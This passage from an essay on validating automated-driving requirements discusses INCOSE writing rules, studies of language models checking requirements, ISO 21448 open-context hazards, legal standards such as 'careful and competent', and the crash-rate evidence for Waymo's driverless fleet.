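Tracing means recording which need each requirement came from and which requirements each need led to. If a need has no requirements, something is missing. A requirement without a source is probably unnecessary, and INCOSE would remove it.

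Tracing alone would not catch the problem with the ten-second wait, because that requirement is linked to the children's need and a report on the links would show the need as covered. The explanation that INCOSE recommends recording with each requirement is more useful. If it reads "a child crosses a two-lane road in six seconds", a reviewer can see that the writer was thinking of only one child.

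Requirement validation, which compares the requirement with the intent of the need, is the activity most likely to catch the mistake. INCOSE recommends that the people responsible for the requirements review them with the developers and with those who will later verify and validate the system. The reviewers can do the calculation about the second child in about a minute and find, without testing a car, that the requirement is not sufficient for the need, in Kannan and Salado's terms.

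The team might then adopt the version in which the car waits while the lights flash. This version assumes that bus drivers keep the lights flashing until every child is out of the road, which is part of the domain knowledge, K, in Zave and Jackson's scheme. The team can check this assumption by talking to bus drivers or watching some bus stops for a week. If some drivers switch the lights off early, the team can add a requirement that the car must not move off while anyone is in its path.

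The most convincing argument for disciplined requirements work is that each round of analysis removes an error the tests would have missed, at a small fraction of the cost of finding it on the street. The same methods would deal with the fifty-metre rule and the omission of pedestrians away from crosswalks. But all of these examples are invented, with one deliberate mistake each, so they show that reviewers can find such errors, not how many they would find in a long set of real requirements, where nobody knows in advance where to look.

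Completeness is harder to achieve. Under the guide's standard, a complete set of requirements requires analyzing "all possible conditions". INCOSE accepts that some abnormal conditions may be discovered only during development or after the system is in use. It suggests adding an "else" clause that states what the system should do in any situation the other clauses do not cover. For a robotaxi, the clause might require the car to slow down and stop.

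An "else" clause closes the gap in the written requirement, but the car still has to recognise when no other clause applies, and an unfamiliar situation may look like a familiar one. Stopping may also be the wrong response, for example on a railway crossing. INCOSE says that stakeholders must confirm the behaviour in such cases, but they will find it hard to judge a default response if nobody can tell them when the car will use it.

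### Evidence on controlled language

Researchers have done a good deal of work on whether structured wording helps. A *controlled natural language* is a version of an ordinary language, such as English, with restricted vocabulary, grammar and meaning. The sentence patterns that INCOSE recommends are a simple example. A typical pattern begins with "when" and a condition, then names the system, followed by "shall", an action and its object.

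A controlled language is a compromise between free prose, which is easy to read but often ambiguous, and formal logical notation, which is exact. A customer who cannot read the formal notation cannot confirm that it expresses what they meant. Both the school-bus driver and the test engineer can read a controlled language, so it should help with requirement validation as well as with testing.

*Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 133 studies published between 2000 and May 2024. The approaches include templates with blanks to fill in, patterns that add advice on when to use a template, and sets of linguistic rules. Most are for general use. Among the rest, car-making is one of the two most common fields.

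After more than twenty years of proposals, the evidence for these approaches is still thin. Darif and colleagues found that researchers had tried most of them only on small demonstration examples or had not validated them at all. Most also lacked supporting software, and few were used in industry or by other researchers. This lack of evidence does not show that the approaches fail.

Darif and colleagues summarise some earlier studies that are more encouraging. Kopczynska and colleagues asked 107 participants to evaluate templates for requirements about qualities such as speed and reliability. A catalogue of templates led to more complete, clear and verifiable requirements, and gathering them took no longer. Data from 41 industrial projects suggested that maintaining such a catalogue requires little effort only once it is mature, which takes time.

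Großer and colleagues compared five well-known templates, using measures based on 39 rules from standards and guidelines, and found that four of the templates improved the quality of requirements. This result is partly circular, because a template that imposes form will tend to do well on rules about form. The ten-second requirement would also do well on those rules. Neither study measured whether the finished systems met people's needs better, which is what matters for validation.

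### What software can check and rewrite

Software can apply wording rules much faster than people. The modelling tool that Mulholland and colleagues describe applies them by searching for words such as "any". In principle, language models can also judge whether a sentence is ambiguous or incomplete.

*AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering* (Levy, Winokur and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models' judgements of requirements with those of systems engineers. The requirements came from a graduate project to track surgical instruments in operating theatres with radio tags. The researchers picked 20 requirements on which the models disagreed and sent more than 300 engineers a survey asking whether each was acceptable and which criteria it violated. Twenty-one engineers completed the survey, most of whom had at least eight years of experience.

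Levy and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the engineers' individual judgements 85% of the time, compared with 48% for Llama 3 and 45% for GPT-4. The 85% figure cannot be right as described, because by the paper's own counts the engineers disagreed so much that no single set of answers could have matched more than about 69% of their judgements. The figure would make sense if Claude had agreed with the majority of engineers on 17 of the 20 requirements.

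Even that would be weak evidence about Claude's judgement, because the majority found fault with 18 of the 20 requirements, so a program that rejected every requirement without reading it would have scored 90%. In a second experiment, on sorting software requirements by type, Levy and colleagues attribute the same low score to Claude in the text but to GPT-4 in a table. It is safer not to rely on the exact numbers or the ranking of the models.

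The disagreement among the engineers is more informative. For one requirement, 10 of 19 found a problem and 9 did not. The sample probably exaggerates the disagreement, since the researchers chose requirements that had already divided the models. But if experienced engineers can split almost evenly over one sentence, a requirement's quality is less objective than a numbered list of rules makes it look.

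More importantly for validation, the models assessed only seven of the nine characteristics of single statements. Levy and colleagues left out "Conforming", because it depends on each organisation's style, and "Correct", because it requires knowledge of the field and a check against the underlying analysis. They assumed that current AI methods were too unreliable for this but did not test the assumption, so the study provides no evidence on whether a model would notice the problem with the ten-second wait.

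Levy and colleagues did find what they call a "rationale gap". The models and the engineers often flagged the same requirement for revision, but for different reasons. The models tended to flag broken rules, while the engineers were more concerned with ambiguity, missing context and the requirement's purpose. The paper therefore suggests using models for a first pass, to flag vague wording and split compound statements, and having engineers decide whether a requirement is necessary and feasible.

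Other researchers use language models to rewrite requirements. Feneberger and Plösch (2026), in *Semi-Automated Requirement Refactoring for INCOSE Guideline Compliance*, found that simply asking a language model to improve requirements fixed some problems but created new ones, including redundant or incorrect information. Their tool works from the INCOSE rules and prompts the engineer for input whenever a requirement is ambiguous or lacks information. On 75 requirements whose rule violations they had labelled by hand, the tool reduced the average number of violated rules per requirement by 59%, and 92% of its suggested improvements did not change the meaning.

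Asking the engineer is sensible because nothing in the phrase "behave safely near school buses" implies six metres or 99.9%. A tool that filled in these figures without asking would be inventing requirements. The 8% of suggestions that changed the meaning are a concern because they may read as smoothly as the others. At that rate, a team with 1,000 suggestions would have to find about 80 that changed the meaning.

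Feneberger and Plösch designed the tool to improve the wording and keep the meaning, so when it works as intended, it also preserves mistakes in meaning. It should therefore leave the ten-second wait in place.

These results probably understate what software can do now. The models that Levy and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind those available in late 2026. INCOSE's view that no language tool could validate requirements also dates from 2023. A current model given both the children's need and the ten-second requirement might well work out that the second child would still be in the road, and a team should ask it. It might also suggest stakeholders whom the team had forgotten. It could raise the possibility that some bus drivers switch off their lights too early, but somebody would still have to go and find out whether they do.

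## The case that no written requirements can cover open roads

Some engineers accept that careful writing and analysis remove many mistakes from requirements, but they expect public roads to keep producing situations that no team has considered. For example, a robotaxi team may learn from bus drivers that some of them switch off their lights too early, and correct its requirements. The next month, the city may paint a new kind of crossing or move a bus stop to just beyond a bend. If these engineers are right, better wording will not remove the limit on validation, because that limit comes from the roads themselves.

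### What makes a road an open context

The most general version of the argument comes from *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), by Poddey, Brade and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch. They use *open context* to mean a real-world environment with infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so nobody can describe it completely. The environment also keeps changing after the system goes on sale. For instance, rental electric scooters spread through many cities within a couple of years.

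A requirement to stay at least a metre from every cyclist covers infinitely many cyclist positions, so the infinite variety of situations on open roads does not by itself prove that written requirements cannot cover them. The argument also depends on there being details that nobody thought to mention and that change what the car should do.

Poddey and colleagues argue that a system's purpose, its context and its technical solution depend on one another. Metal structures beside the road matter to a car with radar. Heat radiation may not matter unless the car has a heat sensor or the heat disturbs another sensor. A team therefore cannot finish its list of relevant road features before it has chosen the sensors, and it has to revisit the list whenever it adds a new one. The purpose is also hard to specify, because people can often say what they expect of a car in a given situation but cannot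 list all the situations in advance. They use general statements instead, which different readers apply differently.

Stated more carefully, the claim is that no set of requirements is both specific enough to build and test from and complete for an open road. A general requirement such as "The ADS shall not injure anyone" applies on every road, but a tester cannot derive a test from it without deciding which situations to stage.

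Every step from the first idea to the finished code replaces one description with another, which matches the first only under certain assumptions. If an assumption fails, the result is what Poddey and colleagues call a *deductive gap*. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives some typical assumptions for software that plans a car's path along German motorways. The initial ODD contains "no pedestrians or bicycles", and all vehicles in it drive forward only.

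These are sensible assumptions about a motorway, but drivers can get out of broken-down cars and some people do drive the wrong way, and writing the assumptions into an ODD prevents neither. Other entries are more cautious, and the road friction range even includes the wet leaves from the braking example. Conrad and Schildbach also use this ODD only as the starting point for a safety analysis, and other software can already report pedestrians to their planner.

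Testing may not expose a false assumption, because engineers tend to design the tests around the same assumption. If a simulator generates only vehicles that drive in the correct direction, a million simulated kilometres won't test how the system handles wrong-way drivers. Poddey and colleagues call the result a *misleading argument* and consider it much worse than missing evidence, which a team would at least know about.

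They also explain that adding detail later cannot correct such an omission, because each stage of development builds only on the description from the previous stage. The team has to return to the stage where it left the situation out and redo the work from there.

Poddey and colleagues make a conceptual argument. They offer definitions and procedures for repeated revision, but do not measure how often a well-prepared team encounters road situations it did not anticipate. They give good reason to expect that some gaps in the requirements will remain, but they do not show how large those gaps are.

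### How ISO 21448 organises the search for surprises

ISO 21448, the standard on the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), gives the car industry a procedure for finding such gaps. Czarnecki and Kuwajima go through its activities:

1. The team describes the system, its ODD, its uses and its driving policy.
2. It identifies behaviour that could lead to harm, such as failing to brake. It judges how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in situations where it could occur, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. It also sets the acceptance criteria.
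3. It looks for the causes, which are insufficiencies of specification or performance, and for the *triggering conditions* that activate them. It then estimates how likely the harm is.
4. If the risk is too high, the team changes the system and repeats the analysis.
5. It tests the system in the hazardous scenarios it knows about and explores for ones it does not know about.
6. It evaluates the remaining risk and decides whether to release the system.
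7. It goes on looking for problems once the system is in service, and feeds them back into the process.

Suppose a robotaxi's specification lets it drive over any object less than 10 centimetres high. That rule is an insufficiency of specification, though it is usually harmless. It becomes harmful under a triggering condition, here a fire hose lying across the street. If the car drives over the hose, the crew inside the burning building may lose water. A better camera would not help, because the car detected the hose and did what its designers specified.

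The standard sorts scenarios into four classes, depending on whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car waits at a marked crossing while somebody crosses | The team has learned that the car drives over fire hoses |
| Unknown | The car would cope with a street parade, but nobody has considered one | The car drives over fire hoses, and nobody has thought of it |

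Exploration turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one, and redesign then makes it non-hazardous. The aim is to make the sets of known and unknown hazardous scenarios both small enough. The team can list the known ones and fix them one by one. It cannot count the unknown ones, and can only observe how often exploration finds something new.

The rate at which test cars meet unforeseen hazards can be misleading, because a few common kinds of hazard and many rare ones can produce the same rate at first. Suppose ten test cars drive a total of 80 hours a day and meet an unforeseen hazard about once every 1,000 hours. If ten kinds of situation are responsible, each arising once in 10,000 hours, the cars will have met half of them after about 87 days. If a thousand kinds are responsible, each arising once in a million hours, meeting half of them will take about 24 years. A fleet of 1,000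 robotaxis, each driving 20 hours a day, would meet half of the thousand kinds in five weeks, but while carrying passengers.

Poddey and colleagues criticised a 2018 draft of the standard for a gap in its coverage of complex systems on open roads. The draft covered only driver assistance, and they wanted more in it on validation after release. The 2022 edition extends to Level 5 and includes a clause on the operation phase, which addresses at least part of the criticism.

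### What the standard leaves to the developer

The third activity includes finding insufficiencies of specification, and the fourth lets the team correct them. The standard also provides for vehicle-level requirements on the intended behaviour and requires the specification and design to be traceable. However, according to Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, it does not explain how to write down that behaviour. This matters because a team can hardly search for errors in a specification that consists partly of unwritten ideas about good driving.

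Their remedy is the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis. It starts from *norm behaviour*, which is how drivers are generally expected to behave, legally, socially and ethically. These expectations may be vague, and some may conflict. The method turns them into *target behaviour*, which is what the car shall do in one particular scenario once somebody has settled the conflicts.

In the worked example, a car approaches a marked pedestrian crossing in a German town. The engineers first choose their legal sources, section 26 of the German Road Traffic Regulation and its administrative guideline. Drivers must let pedestrians cross if the pedestrians foreseeably intend to use the crossing. The engineers then analyse the scenario as German lawyers analyse a case: they pose a question about the driver's duties, collect the legal conditions, check each one against the scenario and state the result. The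 law does not define a foreseeable intention, so they write down the assumption that a pedestrian near the crossing intends to use it.

Next they build two *ontologies*, formal vocabularies of things and relations that software can reason about. One describes the street, including its signs, markings and people. The other describes the behaviour, and it divides the area around the car into a grid of 12 zones. Rules connect the two:

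- If the car has detected the crossing's sign and road markings and is close to them, there is a valid crossing.
- If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
- If the pedestrian intends to cross, the car shall keep its lane and stop.

A program checks the rules for contradictions, after which experts have to judge whether they are right.

Salem and colleagues tried the rules on two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian stands beside the crossing, and the rules make the car stop. In the other, the pedestrian steps into the road between the car and the crossing. That position is in a different zone, so the program does not classify the pedestrian as near the crossing. The car continues at its desired speed and hits the pedestrian.

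The flaw arose when the engineers turned the word "near" into a zone on the grid. In the legal analysis, the pedestrian counted as near the crossing in both scenarios, so the car had to stop in both. The flaw is therefore a small deductive gap of the kind that worried Poddey and colleagues. The consistency check did not detect it because the rules did not contradict one another.

To fix the flaw, Salem and colleagues removed the exact position from the rule. German courts have sometimes allowed people to cross outside the markings, which supports this change. But the car now stops for anyone standing on the pavement near a crossing, even someone just waiting for a friend. The next version would have to account for the pedestrian's posture, which would require further rules and assumptions.

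The example shows that the method makes a flaw easier to repair. An engineer can trace the braking rule back through the written assumption to a paragraph of the law and see which step to change. Other researchers have translated German traffic law directly into formal logic, but Salem and colleagues object that this hides the assumptions inside the formulas.

The study by Salem and colleagues is much weaker evidence that the method finds flaws nobody suspects. People chose both scenarios and modelled them by hand, and the second revealed the problem because somebody had thought of a pedestrian who ignores the markings. The researchers say that they have not investigated how well the method scales, and that one section of the traffic code does not represent every stakeholder's needs.

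### Deciding which gaps matter most

A team that finds many flaws also has to decide which of them make the car too dangerous. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) propose a procedure for this in *Risk Management Core*. It needs a list of known hazards, a catalogue of scenarios and criteria for acceptable risk. Engineers estimate the risk, compare it with the criteria, choose measures to reduce it and repeat until it meets the criteria.

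The risk analysis of a behaviour specification has two rounds. The first covers harm that would occur even if the car did exactly what the specification says, so the specification itself is the source. The second covers departures from the specified behaviour, such as failing to stop because the car has not detected a pedestrian. If T is the set of specified behaviours and H the set of hazardous ones, the first round covers behaviours in both sets and the second covers those in H but not in T. The combined risk must stay below the acceptable level.

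This clearly separates the two kinds of insufficiency. A team that starts with detection failures may spend months improving its cameras while the specification requires the car to keep driving.

Salem and colleagues use the same pedestrian crossing in a numerical example. They imagine 1,000 automated vans in Berlin, each driving 22 hours a day all year, or about 8 million hours in total. They assume that each van has three near misses a year with pedestrians at crossings and that one in 3,000 of these is fatal. That makes one death a year across the fleet, or 1.25 per 10 million hours.

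The paper bases its fatality rate for human drivers on one recorded pedestrian death at a Berlin crossing between 2006 and 2011. With about 359 million hours of driving a year, that is roughly 4.6 deaths per 10 billion hours, so the imaginary vans are some 270 times as deadly. The paper misprints Berlin's annual mileage as 8.6 million kilometres, but the calculation needs 8.6 billion. With the printed figure, the vans would be safer than the human drivers.

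Salem and colleagues say that these are rough assumptions, so the result does not measure how dangerous real vans are. It shows how to express a gap in the specification as a quantity that people can compare and argue about. Their proposed treatment includes a new requirement that a car which detects a crossing must "reliably" detect pedestrians' intention to cross. INCOSE would reject "reliably" as vague. The requirement also applies only where there is a crossing, so covering people who cross elsewhere would take another requirement.

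After this change, the collision no longer occurs in either of the catalogue's two scenarios. Salem and colleagues exclude the risk from an incomplete catalogue, although on an open road that risk may well be the larger part of the problem.

### People who bear the risk without paying

Even when everyone foresees a situation, people may want the car to do different things. In the crossing example, Salem and colleagues suggest that passengers might like the car to stop only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians might expect it to slow down early and respect their right of way. An engineer could write a precise requirement for either preference.

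Under INCOSE's arrangement, the paying customer owns the needs and so decides what they are. This works well when a railway orders a signalling system, because it stops the supplier from building whatever is convenient and calling it the customer's need. On public streets, it leaves out pedestrians, schools and fire services, who bear some of a robotaxi's risk without being its customers. The company can consult them as stakeholders, but they do not make the final decision.

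In the burning building example, people's needs conflict. The passenger wants to get past. The fire crew wants the street clear at once, even if the car has to mount the kerb. Somebody in a wheelchair on the pavement would prefer that cars never do that. If the company records only the passenger's need, every requirement it derives can still be "correct" in INCOSE's sense.

One technical response is to rank the rules. Salem and colleagues discuss *rulebooks*, proposed by Censi and colleagues, in which each rule has a measure of how badly a planned manoeuvre would break it. The car chooses the manoeuvre that does best under the ranking. A rulebook might place the fire crew's access above the kerb rule and a person's safety above both. But Salem and colleagues point out that the right ranking can depend on the situation. Somebody therefore still has to justify each ranking and record the reasons.

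An automated driving system could avoid the ranking by minimizing the total expected harm to everybody, but this may not be permissible. According to Salem and colleagues, a German ethics commission ruled in 2017 that, in unavoidable accidents, nobody may offset victims against one another or distinguish between them by age, sex or physical condition. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Car-safety standards focus on physical injury, while a shopkeeper may care about a damaged front window.

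Disagreement only partly supports the case against written requirements. A public authority can settle many conflicts, and engineers can write its decisions down as requirements. The remaining conflicts depend on details of the situation, and neither the authority nor the engineers can list every situation.

### What "careful and competent" leaves open

Lawmakers have mostly not tried to write requirements for every situation on open roads. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The UN draft regulation has a similar benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*.

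These phrases are better understood as stated needs, because they make poor requirements. "Careful" and "competent" are as vague as the "safely" that INCOSE's rules removed from the school-bus sentence, and neither comes with a number.

The vagueness may well be deliberate. Salem and colleagues, one of whom works at an institute for law, write that undefined terms create uncertainty but keep the legal system flexible and let it develop. One such term, the "foreseeable" intention to cross, can apply to somebody on an electric scooter or to a new design of crossing without a change in the law.

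A team could try to make "careful" precise for a parked ice-cream van by requiring that the ADS not exceed 20 km/h within 10 metres of one. This has the advantages of the precise school-bus requirement, and two companies will read it the same way. On a dry road, a car at that speed that brakes fully after half a second stops in just under 5 metres. It would stop in time for a child who steps out 6 metres ahead, but not for one who runs out 3 metres ahead. A careful driver who saw small feet under the van would go slower than 20 km/h. The same driver might see no reason to slow down for a closed van on an empty street at three in the morning.

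Making the standard precise therefore makes it easier to turn into requirements, but also moves it further from what people need. The vague version stays close to that need. A careful driver would not stop in a cycle lane and force a cyclist into traffic, so a robotaxi that does so fails the standard, even if nobody mentioned cyclists. But turning the vague version into testable requirements takes many steps, and the team can make mistakes at each one. If lawmakers adopted the 20 km/h rule instead, engineers would be unlikely to misread it, but a car could comply and still hit the child.

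It also matters who interprets the vague words. A company can explain away test results under its own requirement to "behave safely", but a court that applies "careful and competent" can reject the explanation. However, courts usually rule after a crash, so the company still needs precise requirements of its own to decide before launch. Its written assumptions also give the court something definite to examine.

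### How standards and the UN rules treat unfinished specifications

Standards bodies and regulators have mostly not required a complete specification. They ask for an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough, and for a way to notice when that argument fails.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that reached its third edition in 2023, requires such an argument, called a *safety case*, and does not set out how the vehicle must drive. According to Salem and colleagues, the standard requires developers to identify "potentially relevant hazards" and to record each hazard and the state of its treatment in a log. Developers must also define indicators that show, during operation, whether the claims in the safety case still hold. The standard therefore allows for an incomplete list of hazards, although its users must still argue that the list is good enough.

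ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers the design, verification and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It is a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard, and it replaced the 2020 report ISO/TR 4804. According to Salem and colleagues' summary, the earlier report already distinguished traffic rules that a car can apply directly, such as the meaning of a stop sign, from rules that developers have to interpret.

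The UN rules consist of two parallel texts. Countries have to write the first, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, into their own law. Canada will probably update its vehicle standards over the coming years, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The second, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries in the 1958 agreement. Its objection period runs until the end of January 2027, so it was not in force in early December 2026.

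Neither text is meant to list everything a car must do. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's briefing, notes that the draft relies on a safety case and prescribes no single performance figure. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). At an earlier meeting, China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, so individual countries may supply some of the precision.

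The UN's experts are also still working out what their requirements mean. Their draft guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), was due for restructuring before a meeting in September 2026. In October, a UN workshop began discussing how to apply the rules in practice and what to amend (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The FIA, the world motoring federation, likewise describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the beginning of a framework that will have to evolve.

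### Watching for what the specification missed

Defenders of disciplined requirements can reply that a specification need not be complete, because a team can release a car with a good one, watch for gaps and close them as they appear. Poddey and colleagues largely agree, and recommend a similar process, which they call *ongoing validation*. But they think requirements for an open road never become so good that passing the tests derived from them is enough.

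Their main tool is the *assumption monitor*, a measurement that shows when the world differs from what the designers expected. They want monitors to be independent of the designers' assumptions, since a monitor built on those assumptions would miss the same problems. At the pedestrian crossing, a program that checks whether the car stops for everyone "near" the crossing would use the faulty zones and report no problem. A program that records each time a moving car passes within a metre of a person would detect the pedestrian who ignored the markings. If the cameras miss the pedestrian, both programs fail, and the company must rely on another sensor or a complaint to learn of the problem.

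A good monitor can detect small incidents before anyone gets hurt. Poddey and colleagues expect that, without one, a dangerous gap will be discovered only through a serious loss, which the team's existing models will not explain. If a car meets a need only by accident, its designers may also not notice when public expectations change and the same behaviour becomes unacceptable.

How well monitoring works depends on how fast the fleet finds new hazards compared with how fast they appear. Take the 1,000 robotaxis again, and suppose that 20 new kinds of hazardous situation appear every year, each arising once in a million hours of driving. The fleet drives 20,000 hours a day, so it meets each new kind after 50 days on average. If engineers fix each one as soon as a car meets it, about three kinds will be unknown at any time. With only the ten test cars, the number of unknown kinds would eventually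 approach 700.

These invented figures support the reply, because a large fleet can keep the class of unknown hazards small, though never empty. But the fleet still has to encounter each new kind of hazard once before anyone can fix it, which means about 20 first encounters a year regardless of fleet size. Only road records can show how many of them end in a near miss and how many in an injury.

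## The case for validating by results on the road

Supporters of the fourth position would judge an automated driving system by its results, mainly its rates of crashes and injuries, because these can be counted without listing every situation on the road. People want to use the road without getting hurt, and an injury rate measures how often they are hurt. A rule about how a car should brake or wait is only a means to that end, and it can be the wrong one, like the ten-second wait at the school bus.

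Results also include the effects of hazards that no engineer foresaw. A fleet that drives enough ordinary miles meets fire hoses, wrong-way drivers and badly placed bus stops at roughly their real frequency, and any resulting injuries are counted. In the crosswalk example, a count of all injured pedestrians reflects q, the car's success rate away from crosswalks, even if nobody has noticed the gap in the requirements.

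Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, wants people to judge automated vehicles by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by a single viral video, according to Smart Cities Dive. If such data were used for validation, engineers would still need requirements to build the car, but those requirements would not have to be complete for the car to be validated.

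### How many miles it takes

Suppose that crashes of a certain kind happen independently, at a constant average rate of r per mile. The probability that a fleet drives m miles without one is then e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that its true rate is below r, the fleet must drive so far without a crash that a fleet with rate r would manage it only 5% of the time:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

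The US road death rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A fleet would need to drive between 214 and 272 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower.

That national rate is a rough benchmark for a robotaxi, because it includes motorways and country roads. A fair benchmark would also count human-driven vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because a robotaxi company divides its crashes by its own cars' miles only. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but each car has been in one crash per 100 miles.

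Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide such a benchmark in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In four urban areas, excluding motorways, they found 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. The 3/r rule then gives 136 million miles. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the rate was 1.49 drivers per million miles, so the rule gives only 2 million miles.

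Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, can now cover either distance. Its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 271.3 million by the end of June, according to Waymo. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet drives 2 million miles in four days and 136 million in eight months.

The 3/r rule applies only if no crash occurs during the test. If the test plan allows for one crash, the required distance rises to about 4.7/r, and for two it rises to 6.3/r. For fatal crashes, those distances are 215 million and 286 million miles. Waymo's record includes a death. According to *Data*, an article on the Arizona news site Tucson.com, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle in September 2025, fell into the road, and died after another car hit them. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough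 to report a separate result on deaths.

A good fleet can also fail the test by bad luck. One with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 3/r miles without a death. This is why the older estimates were so large. In 2016, Wachenfeld and Winner calculated that validating an automated motorway driver in Germany would take 6.6 billion test kilometres under representative conditions, assuming the system was twice as safe as a human driver, measured by fatal accidents. In the same year, Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation calculated that a car able to drive anywhere in the United States would need up to 11 billion miles for a good chance of confirming a death rate 20% below the human one. Such a car would still kill people during the test, and it takes many deaths to tell two similar rates apart.

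Both estimates are still a fair guide to what a company would have to do to prove a modest reduction in deaths before launch. But they do not apply to injuries, which are far more common, or to reductions as large as those researchers have since found.

### What the driverless fleets' records show

Directly comparing robotaxis' crashes per mile with human drivers' would make the robotaxis look much worse than they are. Since 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report their automated vehicles' crashes, and until June 2025 this included almost any contact, however light. People do not call the police over a scratched bumper, so police records miss many of human drivers' minor crashes.

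Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading descriptions of 736 crashes of automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and asking whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driving without a human. The three readers' judgements were subjective, but they counted every "maybe" against the robotaxis.

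Waymo's researchers compare crashes serious enough to appear in both sets of records, such as those with an injury or an inflated airbag. They raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarizes its main results, and Waymo updates the figures on its website.

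The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability insurance claims instead. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Result for Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Liability claims | 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property claims |
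| Waymo's researchers, 2025 | 56.7 million | Police reports, adjusted | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | About 50 million | Police reports, unadjusted | 68% fewer crashes (95% interval 60–75%) and 81% fewer with non-fatal injuries (68–89%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Police reports, adjusted | 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

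The last figure compares about 3 crashes with an expected 58. If the benchmark is exactly right, random variation in the crash count still leaves a range of about 85% to 99% for the true reduction.

The choice of human benchmark adds more uncertainty than chance does. In San Francisco, Waymo's adjusted benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27 for human drivers in the same urban area. Much of the gap presumably comes from Waymo's two adjustments, which are reasonable because its cars drive mostly in the dense parts of the city, where crashes are more common. A deliberately harsh comparison would set Waymo's broad count of its own injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles, against the unadjusted human rate of 1.49 in the IIHS data, and Waymo's cars would still have 55% fewer. It therefore seems safe to conclude that Waymo's cars have fewer injury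 crashes per mile than human drivers, but how many fewer is much less certain.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car may be old, so the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Swiss Re's study answers this fairly well, because Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer injury claims and 86% fewer property claims than the latest generation of cars, which have modern driver assistance.

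Robotaxis often drive empty, which also complicates the comparison. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside to injure. Teoh and colleagues say this partly explains the low injury rate. But empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction, because Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated, and a Waymo car's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

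All four comparisons are about one company, Waymo. Its competitors publish few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires them to, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This method covers every company that reports to NHTSA but does not measure how often each company's cars crash. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or to cities where Waymo has yet to launch.

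### Splitting a risk budget

A company cannot drive hundreds of millions of driverless miles before deciding whether to begin driverless operation. ISO 21448 offers a way to reduce the distance required. It separates the *acceptance criterion*, which represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, from the *validation target*, a value that a team uses to argue that it has met the criterion. The target can be based on events that are more frequent than injuries.

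Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, examine the standard's example. It divides the acceptable rate of a harm, A, into four factors:

A = R × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity)

R is the rate of a hazardous behaviour, such as braking hard for no reason. The other factors are the probabilities that somebody is in a position to be harmed, that nobody prevents the accident, and that it is severe enough to count.

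Suppose a team accepts one injury from needless braking per 100 million miles. Suppose also that another car is close behind in 10% of needless braking events, that its driver cannot avoid a collision in 5% of those, and that 20% of the collisions injure someone. One needless braking event in 1,000 then causes an injury, so the team can accept one such event per 100,000 miles. By the 3/r rule, it needs to drive about 300,000 miles without needless braking, instead of 300 million without an injury.

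Putze and colleagues find three faults in the standard's version:

- Each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain. The severity of a collision, for instance, depends on how hard the car braked, and not just on whether the driver behind lost control.
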